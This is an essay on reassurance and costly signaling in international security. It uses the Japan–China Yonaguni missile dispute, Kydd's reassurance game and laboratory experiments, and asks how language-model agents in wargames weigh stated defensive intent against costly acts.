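# Stated Defensive Intent and Costly Signals in Language Models' Threat Judgments

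## Reassurance, threat judgments and language-model agents

Reassurance, in international politics, is an attempt to persuade a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. A government can try to reassure a rival in words, by declaring that its forces exist for defense, or in deeds, by giving up something an aggressor would want to keep. The rival must then estimate how likely the government is to be hostile and choose a response based on that estimate. The estimate and the response together make up a threat judgment. Officials make such judgments as part of their work, and researchers now also ask for them from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having the models play or advise states in simulated crises. How well these models distinguish declarations from deeds that an aggressor would avoid is an open question.

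Japan and China disagree over whether a missile unit planned for Yonaguni, a Japanese island about 110 kilometers from Taiwan, is defensive. In November 2025 Japan's defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, visited the island and defended the plan to station a medium-range surface-to-air missile unit there, saying it would make an armed attack on Japan less likely. Asked about this the next day, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning called the missiles "offensive weapons" and the plan a deliberate move that stoked confrontation, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 24, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Koizumi replied that the troops would be "tasked with air defense, not with attacks on other countries", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Rejects China's Claim over Yonaguni Troop Plan*. Neither side has changed its position. By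 April 2026 another Chinese spokesperson was describing "self-defense" as a pretext, China Daily (2026) reported. The missiles have not yet been deployed, and in February Koizumi said fiscal 2030 was the date under consideration, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Deploy Missile Unit on Yonaguni Island in FY 2030*.

### Why one buildup fits two readings

Both readings of Yonaguni are reasonable. An anti-aircraft crew can fire only at what comes within range, which looks defensive. But Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. Similarly, a Chinese planner who expects a war over Taiwan could suppose that interceptors on Yonaguni would protect ships and aircraft taking part in it.

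Scholars call the general problem the security dilemma, an idea that the political scientist John Herz and the historian Herbert Butterfield set out around 1950. In Jervis's definition, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or seaborne trade. Two states that don't want to attack each other can therefore still arm against each other, because each takes the other's precautions as evidence of bad intent.

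The dilemma would nearly vanish if weapons were clearly either offensive or defensive. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to sort them. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this hopeless, since a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some weapons clearly belong to one kind or the other, even if the line between them is blurred. Jervis takes a position between the two. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbor's land, so a state that has little else poses little threat, and short-range aircraft favor the defender more than long-range ones do. But aggressors also build forts, to hold one frontier while they attack across another. And a state satisfied with the status quo may want offensive arms to retake lost territory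 or honor a promise to an ally, or because defense alone would cost too much.

Japan's other purchases show how little the stated purpose helps to tell weapons apart. In March 2026 a Japanese destroyer acquired the ability to launch Tomahawks, long-range American missiles. In *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, March 27, 2026* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026), Koizumi described such weapons as the minimum necessary for self-defense and no threat to other countries. Four days later, in the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, March 31, 2026*, he announced the first deployment of Japanese-made missiles of the same stand-off class, which let troops fire from beyond an invader's reach, and presented them as a deterrent. Japan had given much the same assurance about an interceptor, so the assurance alone does not reveal whether a weapon is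 built to intercept or to strike at a distance.

Mistaking a greedy state for an insecure one, or the reverse, is harmful. Glaser (2024) draws this distinction in *Fear Factor*. The standard prescription for a greedy rival is to strengthen one's forces and communicate resolve, meaning willingness to fight or accept losses over an issue. The same policy toward an insecure rival runs into the security dilemma and may produce the hostility it was meant to deter. In signaling theory, a rival is a benign type if it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting others, and a hostile type if it prefers exploitation. Reassurance is a benign type's effort to show that it is benign.

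### What a liar would pay

Cheap talk is a statement that the sender loses nothing by making, that binds no one and that cannot be checked when it is made. A costly signal is an act or commitment that a hostile sender would lose more by making than a benign one would. The difference between their losses matters more than the size of the loss. A policy brief by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses a looser definition, under which a signal is costly if backing down will do the sender political, reputational or financial harm. This definition covers threats as well as reassurances. A government that spends heavily on missiles signals resolve by showing that it will bear the expense, but the spending does not reassure a neighbor, because an aggressor would gladly have spent the money too.

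The useful test of a reassurance is how much a lying state would lose by giving it. The table lists five common reassurances, roughly from the smallest loss to the largest.

| Reassurance | Price to a state that plans to attack | What holds the price down |
|---|---|---|
| Stated defensive doctrine | Almost nothing at the time; some loss of reputation later | Nearly any weapon fits the doctrine |
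| No-first-use pledge, a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons | Nothing until it breaks the pledge, and by then the war has begun | The warheads stay where they were |
| Unilateral restraint, such as a pause in tests or deployments | Lost time, and whatever lead the pause gives away | The state can resume when it likes |
| Change of force posture, such as disbanding armored units near a border | Part of the means of attack | Units that merely withdraw can come back |
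| Inspection, once inspectors are at work | Exposure, and the loss of surprise | Limits on which sites they see and how much warning they give |

Statements of defensive intent (the top row) have a long record of failing to persuade. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. In an exchange Jervis quotes, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was checking the claim against Germany's forces, and a listener can do little else with cheap talk.

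Changes of force posture carry more information, but they are risky even for honest senders. A state that gives up the means of attack may also give up some of the means of defense, which leaves it more vulnerable if it has misjudged its rival. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that theorists who hold that states can reveal their motives by altering their forces have given an incomplete account of the constraints. A benign state may therefore avoid the act that would prove its good faith, so its failure to disarm is only weak evidence of hostility.

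Some reassurances, such as a pledge a leader makes before a domestic audience, can move from one category to another. CSET classes public commitments, whether made before foreigners or one's own citizens, as "tying hands" because the penalty comes from breaking them, not from making them. The size of that penalty depends on whether voters, courts or party rivals would punish the leader, which a foreign government has to estimate from outside. Japan's pacifist constitution is a commitment of this kind. In the Yonaguni exchange, Mao Ning invoked it along with the country's exclusively defense-oriented policy, then listed rising defense budgets, looser rules on arms exports and a planned retreat from Japan's non-nuclear principles. Beijing was using the commitment to measure how far Tokyo had drifted from it. If a country's own public is willing to see a pledge loosened, the leader risks less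 by breaking it, and the pledge becomes closer to cheap talk.

An offer of inspection that the rival never accepts is even harder to interpret. CSET classes sustained verification under "installment costs", which the sender bears over time after making the commitment, so a sender whose offer is declined never bears them. The offer may still have been risky to make. Suppose a hostile state would lose D if inspectors came, and estimates the chance of acceptance at q. Its expected loss from making the offer is q × D. When q is substantial, a state lying about its intent would hesitate to make the offer, so the offer is some evidence of defensive intent even if the rival declines. When the sender has attached terms that it knows the rival will refuse, q is close to zero and the offer is no better evidence than a press statement. An observer who knows only that inspections were offered and declined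 would need to know the terms to tell these cases apart.

### Putting a language model in the minister's chair

A language-model agent is a language model that researchers or officials give a role, a situation and a set of actions, and whose output they treat as its decision or advice. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe a typical arrangement, adapted from an earlier wargame by Rivera and colleagues. Eight agents, all using the same model, play invented nations over 14 simulated days. A controlling program sends each agent a system prompt, which explains the game and the required answer format, and a second prompt of about 1,800 words, which describes the world as that nation sees it. The agent writes a short passage of thoughts hidden from the other nations and picks from 27 preset actions, ranging from peace negotiations to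 nuclear attack. At the end of each day, another language-model call summarizes what has changed as a result of all the agents' choices, and this summary goes into the next day's prompts.

An agent learns everything about its rival this way, through text. "Nation B says that it seeks only peace" and "Nation B has cut its forces" are two sentences of similar length in the same summary. A minister who hears that a neighbor's tanks have left the border can ask for satellite pictures, but the agent has only the sentence and whatever it can infer from it. The model that plays Nation B also loses nothing by disarming, though the simulated nation may grow weaker if the program tracks its strength. To give the report of force cuts more weight than the claim of peaceful intent, the agent has to infer from the words alone that disarming would have set back a hostile state. Models have been trained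 on a great deal of diplomatic history, so they may well be able to do this. The difference could also get lost, particularly when a second model has summarized the day's events in a paragraph.

Other studies do not use a running game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a single written scenario, names the state it is advising and asks it to choose from a fixed list. For a crisis, the list has five options, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Experts wrote the 151 scenarios, and the researchers gave each version to each model five times with the options in random order, to distinguish real tendencies from the effects of wording or chance. This format leaves out interaction between states, but it lets the researchers change one sentence and see whether the answer changes.

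Governments already use such models, though for more routine work than this. At the US State Department, 62,000 employees use a chat tool for research and drafting, much of it connected with diplomatic cables, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users when Fortune (2026) reported the addition of military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Other plans are more closely related to strategy. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists AI agents to support decisions from campaign planning onward, better simulations and a project on deterrence. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a planning system that combines language models with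 wargames between agents (DefenseScoop, 2025). In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tried language models as umpire, player's assistant and independent faction in a wargame. Its report *From Strategy to Code* (2025) found that the machine-only version was strong on narrative but poor at following procedure.

Models are likely to influence judgments of a rival's intentions indirectly, rather than by being asked whether the rival means war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, yet models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer in Europe who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter. The officer has already assumed an answer about Russian intentions, and the model's reply may reinforce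 that assumption without anyone having asked what Russia intends.

### Belief, forecast and action

A study of how models respond to reassurance can measure at least three things: the probability a model gives that the rival is hostile, its prediction of what the rival will do next, and the action it chooses. Researchers sometimes infer the probability from the action, but the action is a poor indicator of it.

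Simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be the probability that the rival is hostile, L the loss from facing a hostile rival unarmed, and C the loss from arming needlessly against a benign one. If arming fully averts L, a state that minimizes its expected losses arms when pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L). If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent, so an agent that lowers its estimate of p from 60 to 20 percent after the rival admits inspectors will still arm. If L and C were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent and the same evidence would reverse the decision. Jervis gives a historical example. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until another state proved aggressive, while Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait.

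A model can therefore play aggressively while paying close attention to its rival's signals. Mild play does not prove that the model was reassured, since its developer may have trained it to avoid recommending violence whatever it estimates about the rival. The nuclear benchmark scores only the recommended action, so its results cannot distinguish a model that believed a reassurance from one that would have held back anyway.

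An agent's forecast of attack can also differ from its estimate of hostility. A benign state that fears a first strike may strike first, and a hostile one may wait, so an agent can sensibly rate a rival as probably benign and also as likely to attack this week. Private thoughts of the kind Elbaum and Panter's agents write give some evidence of both judgments, but only when the agent happens to mention them. It is more reliable to hold the crisis fixed, vary only the reassurance, and ask for the probability of hostility, the forecast and the action in separate runs, because a model that has just estimated its rival's hostility may choose an action to match.

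## What signaling theory predicts about words and costly acts

How far a reassurance should change an estimate of hostility follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the estimate before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the estimate afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a benign state would send the signal divided by the probability that a hostile state would.

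Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a rival is benign, or odds of 1 to 2 (0.5). The rival then declares that its buildup is defensive. If 95 percent of benign states and 90 percent of hostile ones would declare this, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The odds rise to 0.53 and the probability to about 0.35. Suppose instead that the rival disbands its armored units near the border, and that 60 percent of benign states but only 10 percent of hostile ones would do so. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds to 3 and the probability to 0.75.

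An analyst who weighs the evidence correctly therefore changes their estimate only slightly in response to the statement, by about one percentage point in this case, and much more in response to the act. Silence would have been stronger evidence than the statement. If 5 percent of benign states and 10 percent of hostile ones say nothing, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the probability that the state is benign to 0.20. Repeating the statement adds almost nothing, because a hostile state that has lied once will readily lie again.

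The ratio also lets us compare readers who start with different estimates. An act with a ratio of 6 raises a suspicious reader's estimate that the state is benign from 5 percent to 24 percent, and a trusting reader's from 80 percent to 96 percent. They still disagree, but both have read the act correctly. Dividing a judge's odds after a signal by the odds before it gives the ratio the judge implicitly used. A person or language model whose estimate goes from one-third to one-half has treated the signal as twice as likely to come from a benign state.

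The percentages in these examples are invented. Nobody has a reliable count of how often hostile states disband armored units, so a reader has to work out which types of state would do so from what each type stands to gain and lose.

### Kydd's reassurance game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the best-known model of that reasoning. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argued that reassurance can work if trustworthy actors will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) lay out the game with small whole numbers. Each of two states either cooperates, for instance by not building missiles, or defects by building them.

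| Outcome for a state | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a rival that cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Each state knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability t, which Kydd calls trust. They play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each, and see each other's first move before making the second. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α (alpha), which sets how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second.

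In the second round, a hostile state defects whatever it expects its rival to do, because defecting earns it 2 rather than 1 against a cooperator and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. A benign state that expects benign rivals to cooperate and hostile ones to defect gets 2t − (1 − t) by cooperating and t by defecting, so it does better by cooperating only if t is above one-half. If trust is one-third and there is no earlier round, two benign states will both defect and get nothing, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

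An earlier round can help them avoid this problem. Suppose benign states cooperate in that round and hostile states defect, so each state's first move reveals its type. Two benign states then cooperate again in the second round, while a state that defected faces a wary rival. This pattern lasts only if neither type would gain by acting differently.

Cooperating in the first round lowers a hostile state's payoff by α, from 2α to α against a cooperator and from 0 to −α against a defector. But it also makes the state look benign, so if the rival is benign, which has probability t, the rival will cooperate in the second round and the hostile state can exploit it for a payoff of 2. The expected gain is 2t, so the deception isn't worthwhile if α is greater than 2t.

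A benign state expects to lose less by cooperating. It loses α if the rival is hostile but gains α if the rival is benign, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation. Its expected loss is (1 − t)α − tα, or α(1 − 2t). Its expected reward is again 2t, this time from mutual cooperation in the second round. When trust t is below one-half, a benign state therefore cooperates if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

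Together the conditions give the range of stakes at which the two types separate:

2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t)

At t = 1/3, the range runs from 2/3 to 2. Both types would gain equally from the rival's trust, but the benign state would give up only a third as much as the hostile one to earn it.

Below this range, cooperating sacrifices too little to deter hostile states. At α = 0.2, a hostile state would give up 0.2 for an expected reward of 0.67, so it has reason to imitate a benign one. Hostile states can't all do this, because cooperation would then carry no information, trust would stay at one-third, and no benign state would cooperate in the second round. In the equilibrium that Yoder and Haynes describe, hostile states imitate some of the time and receivers respond with partial trust. Above the range, cooperating is too dangerous for benign states. At α = 3, a benign state would give up 1 for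 the same reward of 0.67, so the theory predicts that it will defect along with the hostile ones, even though cooperating would be very convincing.

When trust, t, is above one-half, benign states will cooperate in the second round without any proof. Hostile states can then behave well while little is at stake and wait for the larger prize. The first-round stakes must exceed 2t to expose the hostile states.

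Two features of the game make its result less encouraging. Universal defection in both rounds is also an equilibrium at every level of trust, though Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better. The range of useful stakes also shrinks quickly as trust falls, from 0.20–0.25 at t = 0.1 to 0.0200–0.0204 (approximately) at t = 0.01. A deeply mistrusted government would have to choose a gesture of almost exactly the right size, which would require knowing how little its rival trusts it.

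### Which costs can reassure

Scholars of signaling usually classify costs by when the sender incurs them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands, the mechanism behind public pledges, from sinking costs, which leaders incur at the outset. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these mechanisms differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of costly signal.

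| Kind of cost | How the sender pays | An example that shows resolve | An example that might reassure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public threat | A public pledge not to attack |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Scrapping bombers |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's country | Hosting inspectors year after year |
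| Reducible | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Buying arms that prove useful if it fights | Converting arms factories to civilian work that pays off if peace lasts |

The same kind of cost can thus serve opposite purposes. Quek estimates that keeping American nuclear weapons at one base in Europe costs about $260 million a year. Such a base can persuade an ally that the United States will defend it, but it does nothing to persuade Russia that the United States is harmless.

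In Kydd's game, a signal can't reassure a rival just by being expensive. Benign and hostile states both value the rival's trust at 2t, so either both would burn a pile of money to earn it or neither would. A reassuring act therefore usually gives up something that only an aggressor would use. Burning money can work for threats because a resolved state values the disputed territory more than a bluffer does and will burn more to get it.

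Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that tied hands are less useful for reassurance than for threats. A leader who intends to fight can threaten in public without penalty, because only leaders who back down are punished. A promise of restraint rarely works the same way, because voters tend to punish concessions more than displays of strength. Kydd has suggested that a leader could publicly adopt a pacifist ideology. Yoder replies that this would also restrain the leader in dealing with third countries, which may be dangerous. Allies might punish a broken promise instead of voters, but only if they disapprove of the change and can safely leave the alliance.

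Sunk costs also make it easier for a state to look tough than to look peaceful. Buying weapons leaves it better armed, whereas cutting forces leaves even an honest state exposed. When honest governments make only weak gestures for that reason, a hostile one can pass for benign by copying those gestures.

### Applying the theory to posture and inspection

Changes in military posture come closest to what Kydd's game requires. Any state that disbands the armored units it would need to invade its neighbor gives up protection, but only a hostile state also gives up a conquest it wanted. The cut must still be neither too small nor too large. Disbanding one company of reservists would hardly slow an invasion, and disbanding the whole army would be reckless for a state with a dangerous neighbor.

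Buying only defensive weapons is less revealing. Yoder points out that when offensive weapons are more effective for their price, a state that refuses them gives up military strength, which makes the signal credible. When defensive weapons are more effective for their price, benign states can choose them without giving anything up, but so will many hostile states, and only the most aggressive will reveal themselves by buying offensive weapons. The signal also depends on telling the two kinds of weapon apart, which is hard for a unit like the one planned for Yonaguni. A treaty is also a weak signal if it benefits both sides equally or favors the signer, since a hostile state would sign it for the advantage. Yoder argues that the terms have to favor the receiver of the signal.

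One way inspection works is through the installment costs that the host bears. Quek notes that some costs of this kind have a weakness, because the sender may stop bearing them. A government that admits inspectors this year can expel them next year, so its promise to keep admitting them may itself need a penalty to back it up.

The other way is more direct, because inspectors let a rival check a statement. Suppose a state says it has dismantled its missiles, and inspectors would catch three-quarters of the states that lied about this. If every benign state has told the truth and every hostile one has lied, all the benign states but only a quarter of the hostile ones get a clean report. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is therefore 4, which would raise the analyst's estimate from one-third to two-thirds, whereas the same statement without inspectors raised it by about one percentage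 point.

A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, the economists Baliga and Sjostrom study a small country that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and faces a larger one. The small country can keep its rival uncertain by refusing inspections, and this ambiguity partly substitutes for building the weapons. A state without such weapons may therefore refuse inspectors to hide its weakness, although this doesn't always protect it from attack.

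### When cheap talk can inform

Receivers can sometimes learn from words alone. Most work on cheap talk starts from a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which an informed sender talks to a receiver who then acts. The closer their interests are, the more precise a believable message can be, and if their interests are directly opposed, no message can be believed. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives the example of a job applicant describing their experience. An employer should be wary if experience simply earns a higher salary. But if the job is flying airliners, an applicant who can't fly has a good reason to admit it, because a crash would hurt both of them. Full disclosure is possible when there is more than one sender and more than one issue, a result of Battaglini's that *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) recounts.

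Trager's 2010 article uses a case from 1876 to argue that adversaries can share enough interests for talk to matter. Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Germany moved no troops and made no public commitment, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. Trager argues that the answer was believable because it risked turning Russia against Germany. A state that comes to see another as hostile may arm, change its alliances or even strike first, and Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

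This mechanism adds far more credibility to threats than to reassurances. A bluffer does not want the reaction that a threat provokes, but a liar benefits when a reassurance leads the rival to relax. In Trager's model, some states that are ready to fight keep quiet about it to catch the other side unprepared. Yoder sees a similar contrast in what states say about their priorities. States that bargain over several disputes gain by being honest about which one they care about most, while a hostile state that wants to reassure will blame its conduct on whichever issue worries the receiver least. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it claimed that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

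The case for peaceful words is stronger in arms races. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models a situation in which nearly every government would like neither side to arm but would arm if it expected the other to. A very few arm regardless. Their existence frightens the most nervous of the others into arming, which makes arming more likely and frightens the next most nervous, and so on. Under some conditions this makes an arms race certain, however rare the governments that always arm are. If the two sides can exchange costless messages first, and such governments are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero.

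A simplified version of the model has three types of government. Normal ones arm only if they are almost sure the rival will, fairly tough ones want to do whatever the rival does, and very tough ones always arm. Normal and very tough governments both send a dovish message, because they mainly want the rival not to arm. Fairly tough governments care most about avoiding a mismatch, so they send a hawkish message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what the rival will do.

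Suppose that 90 percent of governments are normal, 8 percent fairly tough and 2 percent very tough. After a dovish message, the chance that the speaker is very tough rises from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent. The message is still useful because it rules out the fairly tough governments and leaves the listener almost 98 percent sure that the speaker is normal, but it doesn't help the listener distinguish normal governments from very tough ones. Believing the message therefore makes the listener safer on average but leaves it completely exposed when the speaker is very tough, which is rare but matters most.

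Baliga and Sjöström find both kinds of dove in the history of naval talks between Britain and Germany. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, which they read as a sincere attempt to avoid an arms race, but Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, without intending to respect the limit. Their result holds only if the always-arming type is rare and the advantage of striking first is small, because with a large advantage even a government that expects peace may want to attack.

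Robert Aumann, a game theorist, had raised a more basic objection. Each side in such a game wants the other to hold back, regardless of its own plans, so a promise to cooperate should be worthless. The objection doesn't fully apply to the messages only because some governments care more about predicting the rival than about disarming it. It would apply in full if one of the two states were either benign or bent on attack. Both types would then be about equally likely to make a peaceful statement, so the statement's likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

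### The offensive realist objection

Offensive realists hold that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and must compete for power. They doubt that costly acts reveal intentions much better than words do. Yoder and Haynes call this objection a "Goldilocks problem". When a state feels insecure, a military cut large enough to convince a rival is too dangerous even for a benign government. When a state is safe, restraint carries so little risk that a hostile government will also practice it while waiting for a better opportunity. Offensive realists conclude that signals of good intent are either absent or worthless, so a prudent state should act as if its rivals were hostile.

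In Kydd's game, both obstacles appear as the upper and lower limits on α, and there is always some space between them. Being exploited hurts both types equally, but only a hostile state gives up a gain when it declines to exploit others, so a benign state will always accept slightly higher stakes. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Yoder and Haynes add that offensive realists undercut their own position by assuming that states are rational. A rational state can't ignore informative evidence, so it can't assume the worst regardless of what its rival does.

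Charles Glaser replies that arming can itself provoke a benign rival, so a very uncertain state may sometimes run less risk by trying cooperation first. Kydd and others have argued the same. After the realist Sebastian Rosato argued that the intentions of great powers are inscrutable, Glaser and Kydd were among four scholars who answered him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

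Kydd's derivation contradicts the strict version of the realist claim, that no signal can ever suffice. A formal model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay has been offered in support of that claim, but Yoder and Haynes point out that states in the model can only talk, so it may be right about words but doesn't cover disarmament. A weaker version of the claim has more support. At low trust, the useful range of stakes is so narrow that governments could easily miss it, and in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of the game, low trust made cooperation harder than Kydd's theory predicts.

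### Newer models of reassurance

Recent work has mostly relaxed assumptions that made reassurance look easy. Kydd's basic game leaves out changes in the balance of power, which Yoder considers a serious omission in a 2026 article. A rising state that is still weak has to behave well whatever its intentions, and a hostile one has a further reason to, because an early challenge might provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. This made China's cooperative conduct in the early 2000s hard for American observers to interpret. In Bayesian terms, good behavior by a rising state has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than the same behavior by a state at the height of its power.

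Yoder also questions the assumption that a state is either benign or hostile on every issue. China's claims in the South China Sea would matter little to the United States if they reflected national identity or an interest in natural resources, but a great deal if they reflected a wish to control shipping. Uncertainty about a state's goals can also make a friendly act uninformative if the act concerns something the receiver hardly cares about.

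Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study two groups that meet generation after generation, with only an unreliable memory of the last encounter. "Normal" groups want peace if sufficiently reassured, and "bad" ones always fight. Before each meeting, one side can send a private reassurance at a cost that is the same for both types. In equilibrium, normal groups send it only after an alarming memory, and then only sometimes. Bad groups imitate them just often enough to leave the receiver indifferent between cooperating and not. With the benign payoffs from Kydd's game, the receiver would be indifferent at a trust of one-half, so the signal would raise trust only from one-third to one-half. As one would expect when lying costs no more than telling the truth, this signal is much weaker than the one in Kydd's game, which separates the two types perfectly.

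Even so, private reassurance makes conflict between normal groups less likely to begin, although it does not shorten conflicts that have already started. If messages sometimes leak, a leaked success can lead to permanent peace, and a leaked failure can lead to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels, unless the public would respond to one success by forgiving the past.

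Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the four kinds of cost to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival if it acquired AI powerful enough to do so. They warn that penalties that look large today may be trivial beside the gains from overwhelming power, and that American intentions may change when new leaders take office or once the country has such power. A public pledge would be especially weak, since American voters might not punish a leader who broke it to the country's apparent benefit. Patell and Guest put more hope in measures that would make an attack very difficult or impossible. They also note that less reassurance may be enough in practice, because a rival that doubts such power is attainable may only need enough to decide against a preventive war.

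Intentions can also change for the better. *Endogenous Preferences, Credible Signaling, and the Security Dilemma* is a formal study in which the receiver's behavior can alter what the sender wants. A benign state then has a reason to begin cooperating, and to continue even after an unfriendly response, in the hope of winning the other side over. An observer who assumed that preferences are fixed would misread this persistence as naivety.

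### When the receiver is hostile

A benign receiver uses a credible signal to decide whether cooperation is safe. A hostile receiver defects in Kydd's second round whatever it learns, because defecting is its best move against either type of rival. Convincing evidence that a neighbor has disarmed and means no harm still makes the neighbor a more attractive target, because it raises what the hostile state expects to gain by defecting. If benign rivals are going to cooperate, defecting earns that state 2t on average, where t is its estimate of the probability that its rival is benign. An act that raises t from one-third to three-quarters therefore raises the expected payoff from 0.67 to 1.5.

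An attack that follows a reassurance is poor evidence that the attacker misunderstood the reassurance. The attacker may have disbelieved it and attacked out of fear, or believed it and taken advantage. Stronger proof of restraint would calm a frightened state but encourage a predatory one. A language-model agent's aims usually come from its instructions, so one told to gain territory at any cost may attack a neighbor because it correctly understood that the neighbor had disarmed.

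## How people judge reassurance in experiments and in historical records

Kydd's game predicts how a rational receiver would respond to a costly act. To test whether people respond that way, Yoder and Haynes paid 321 participants, nearly all of them Purdue University undergraduates, to play it. They collected 8,046 observations in 18 sessions. For each game, a computer randomly paired the players and made each of them benign or hostile. The chance of being benign, which is the level of prior trust, was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Players knew this chance and their own type, but not their partner's type.

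The payoffs had the same structure as in the theory. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from exploiting a partner, while a hostile player earned $0.67 from mutual cooperation and $1 from exploiting a partner. Either type earned $0.33 if both players defected and nothing if exploited. First-round payoffs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as large. After seeing their partner's first move, players guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were. Then they played the second round. They could not send messages, so cooperating in the first round was the only way to reassure a partner.

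Cooperative signals carried more information when the stakes were higher. Benign players sent less than 60 percent of these signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were benign, and these shares imply likelihood ratios of a little under 1.5 and a little over 5. This is because hostile players soon stopped cooperating as the stakes rose, with a sharp drop between 0.2 and 0.4, while benign players cooperated about as often at 0.6 as at 0.2 and became reluctant only above that. Receivers' trust rose more after cooperation at higher stakes, and benign players were also more likely to cooperate in the second round when more had been at stake in the first.

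Cooperation was far below the prediction. In theory, pairs of benign players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, their highest rate was just over 40 percent, at stakes of 0.6. With trust at two-thirds, the highest rate was 54 percent. With trust at one-third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes, where reassurance should work best. The high-trust result is more surprising, because many benign players wanted proof at a level of trust where they should have needed none.

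Benign players defected 43 percent of the time even when cooperating first had the higher expected payoff, given how others actually played. At high trust and stakes of 0.6, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of $0.91, against $0.65 for defecting. After seeing a partner cooperate, these defectors raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among players who had cooperated themselves. For a player whose trust started at one-half, those increases correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.2 and 3.1. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators.

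Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people and that offensive realists have mistaken it for a rational response to anarchy. This fits the data, but players reported their beliefs after making their first move, and some who had just defected may have wanted to think badly of their partner. Aversion to risk may also have played a part. Players' behavior hardly changed with practice over a session. Whether ministers would be more rational than economics students is unknown, but if they are, the gap between theory and practice would be smaller for them.

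### Words that cost nothing

The Purdue experiment measured the effect of acts without words. Much of the laboratory evidence on words in conflicts concerns threats. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had a defender face eight potential challengers in turn. One-third of the defenders were strong, meaning they earned more by fighting a challenger than by giving way. The rest were weak and earned 160 points for giving way but only 70 for fighting. Challengers did not know which kind they faced, but they could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

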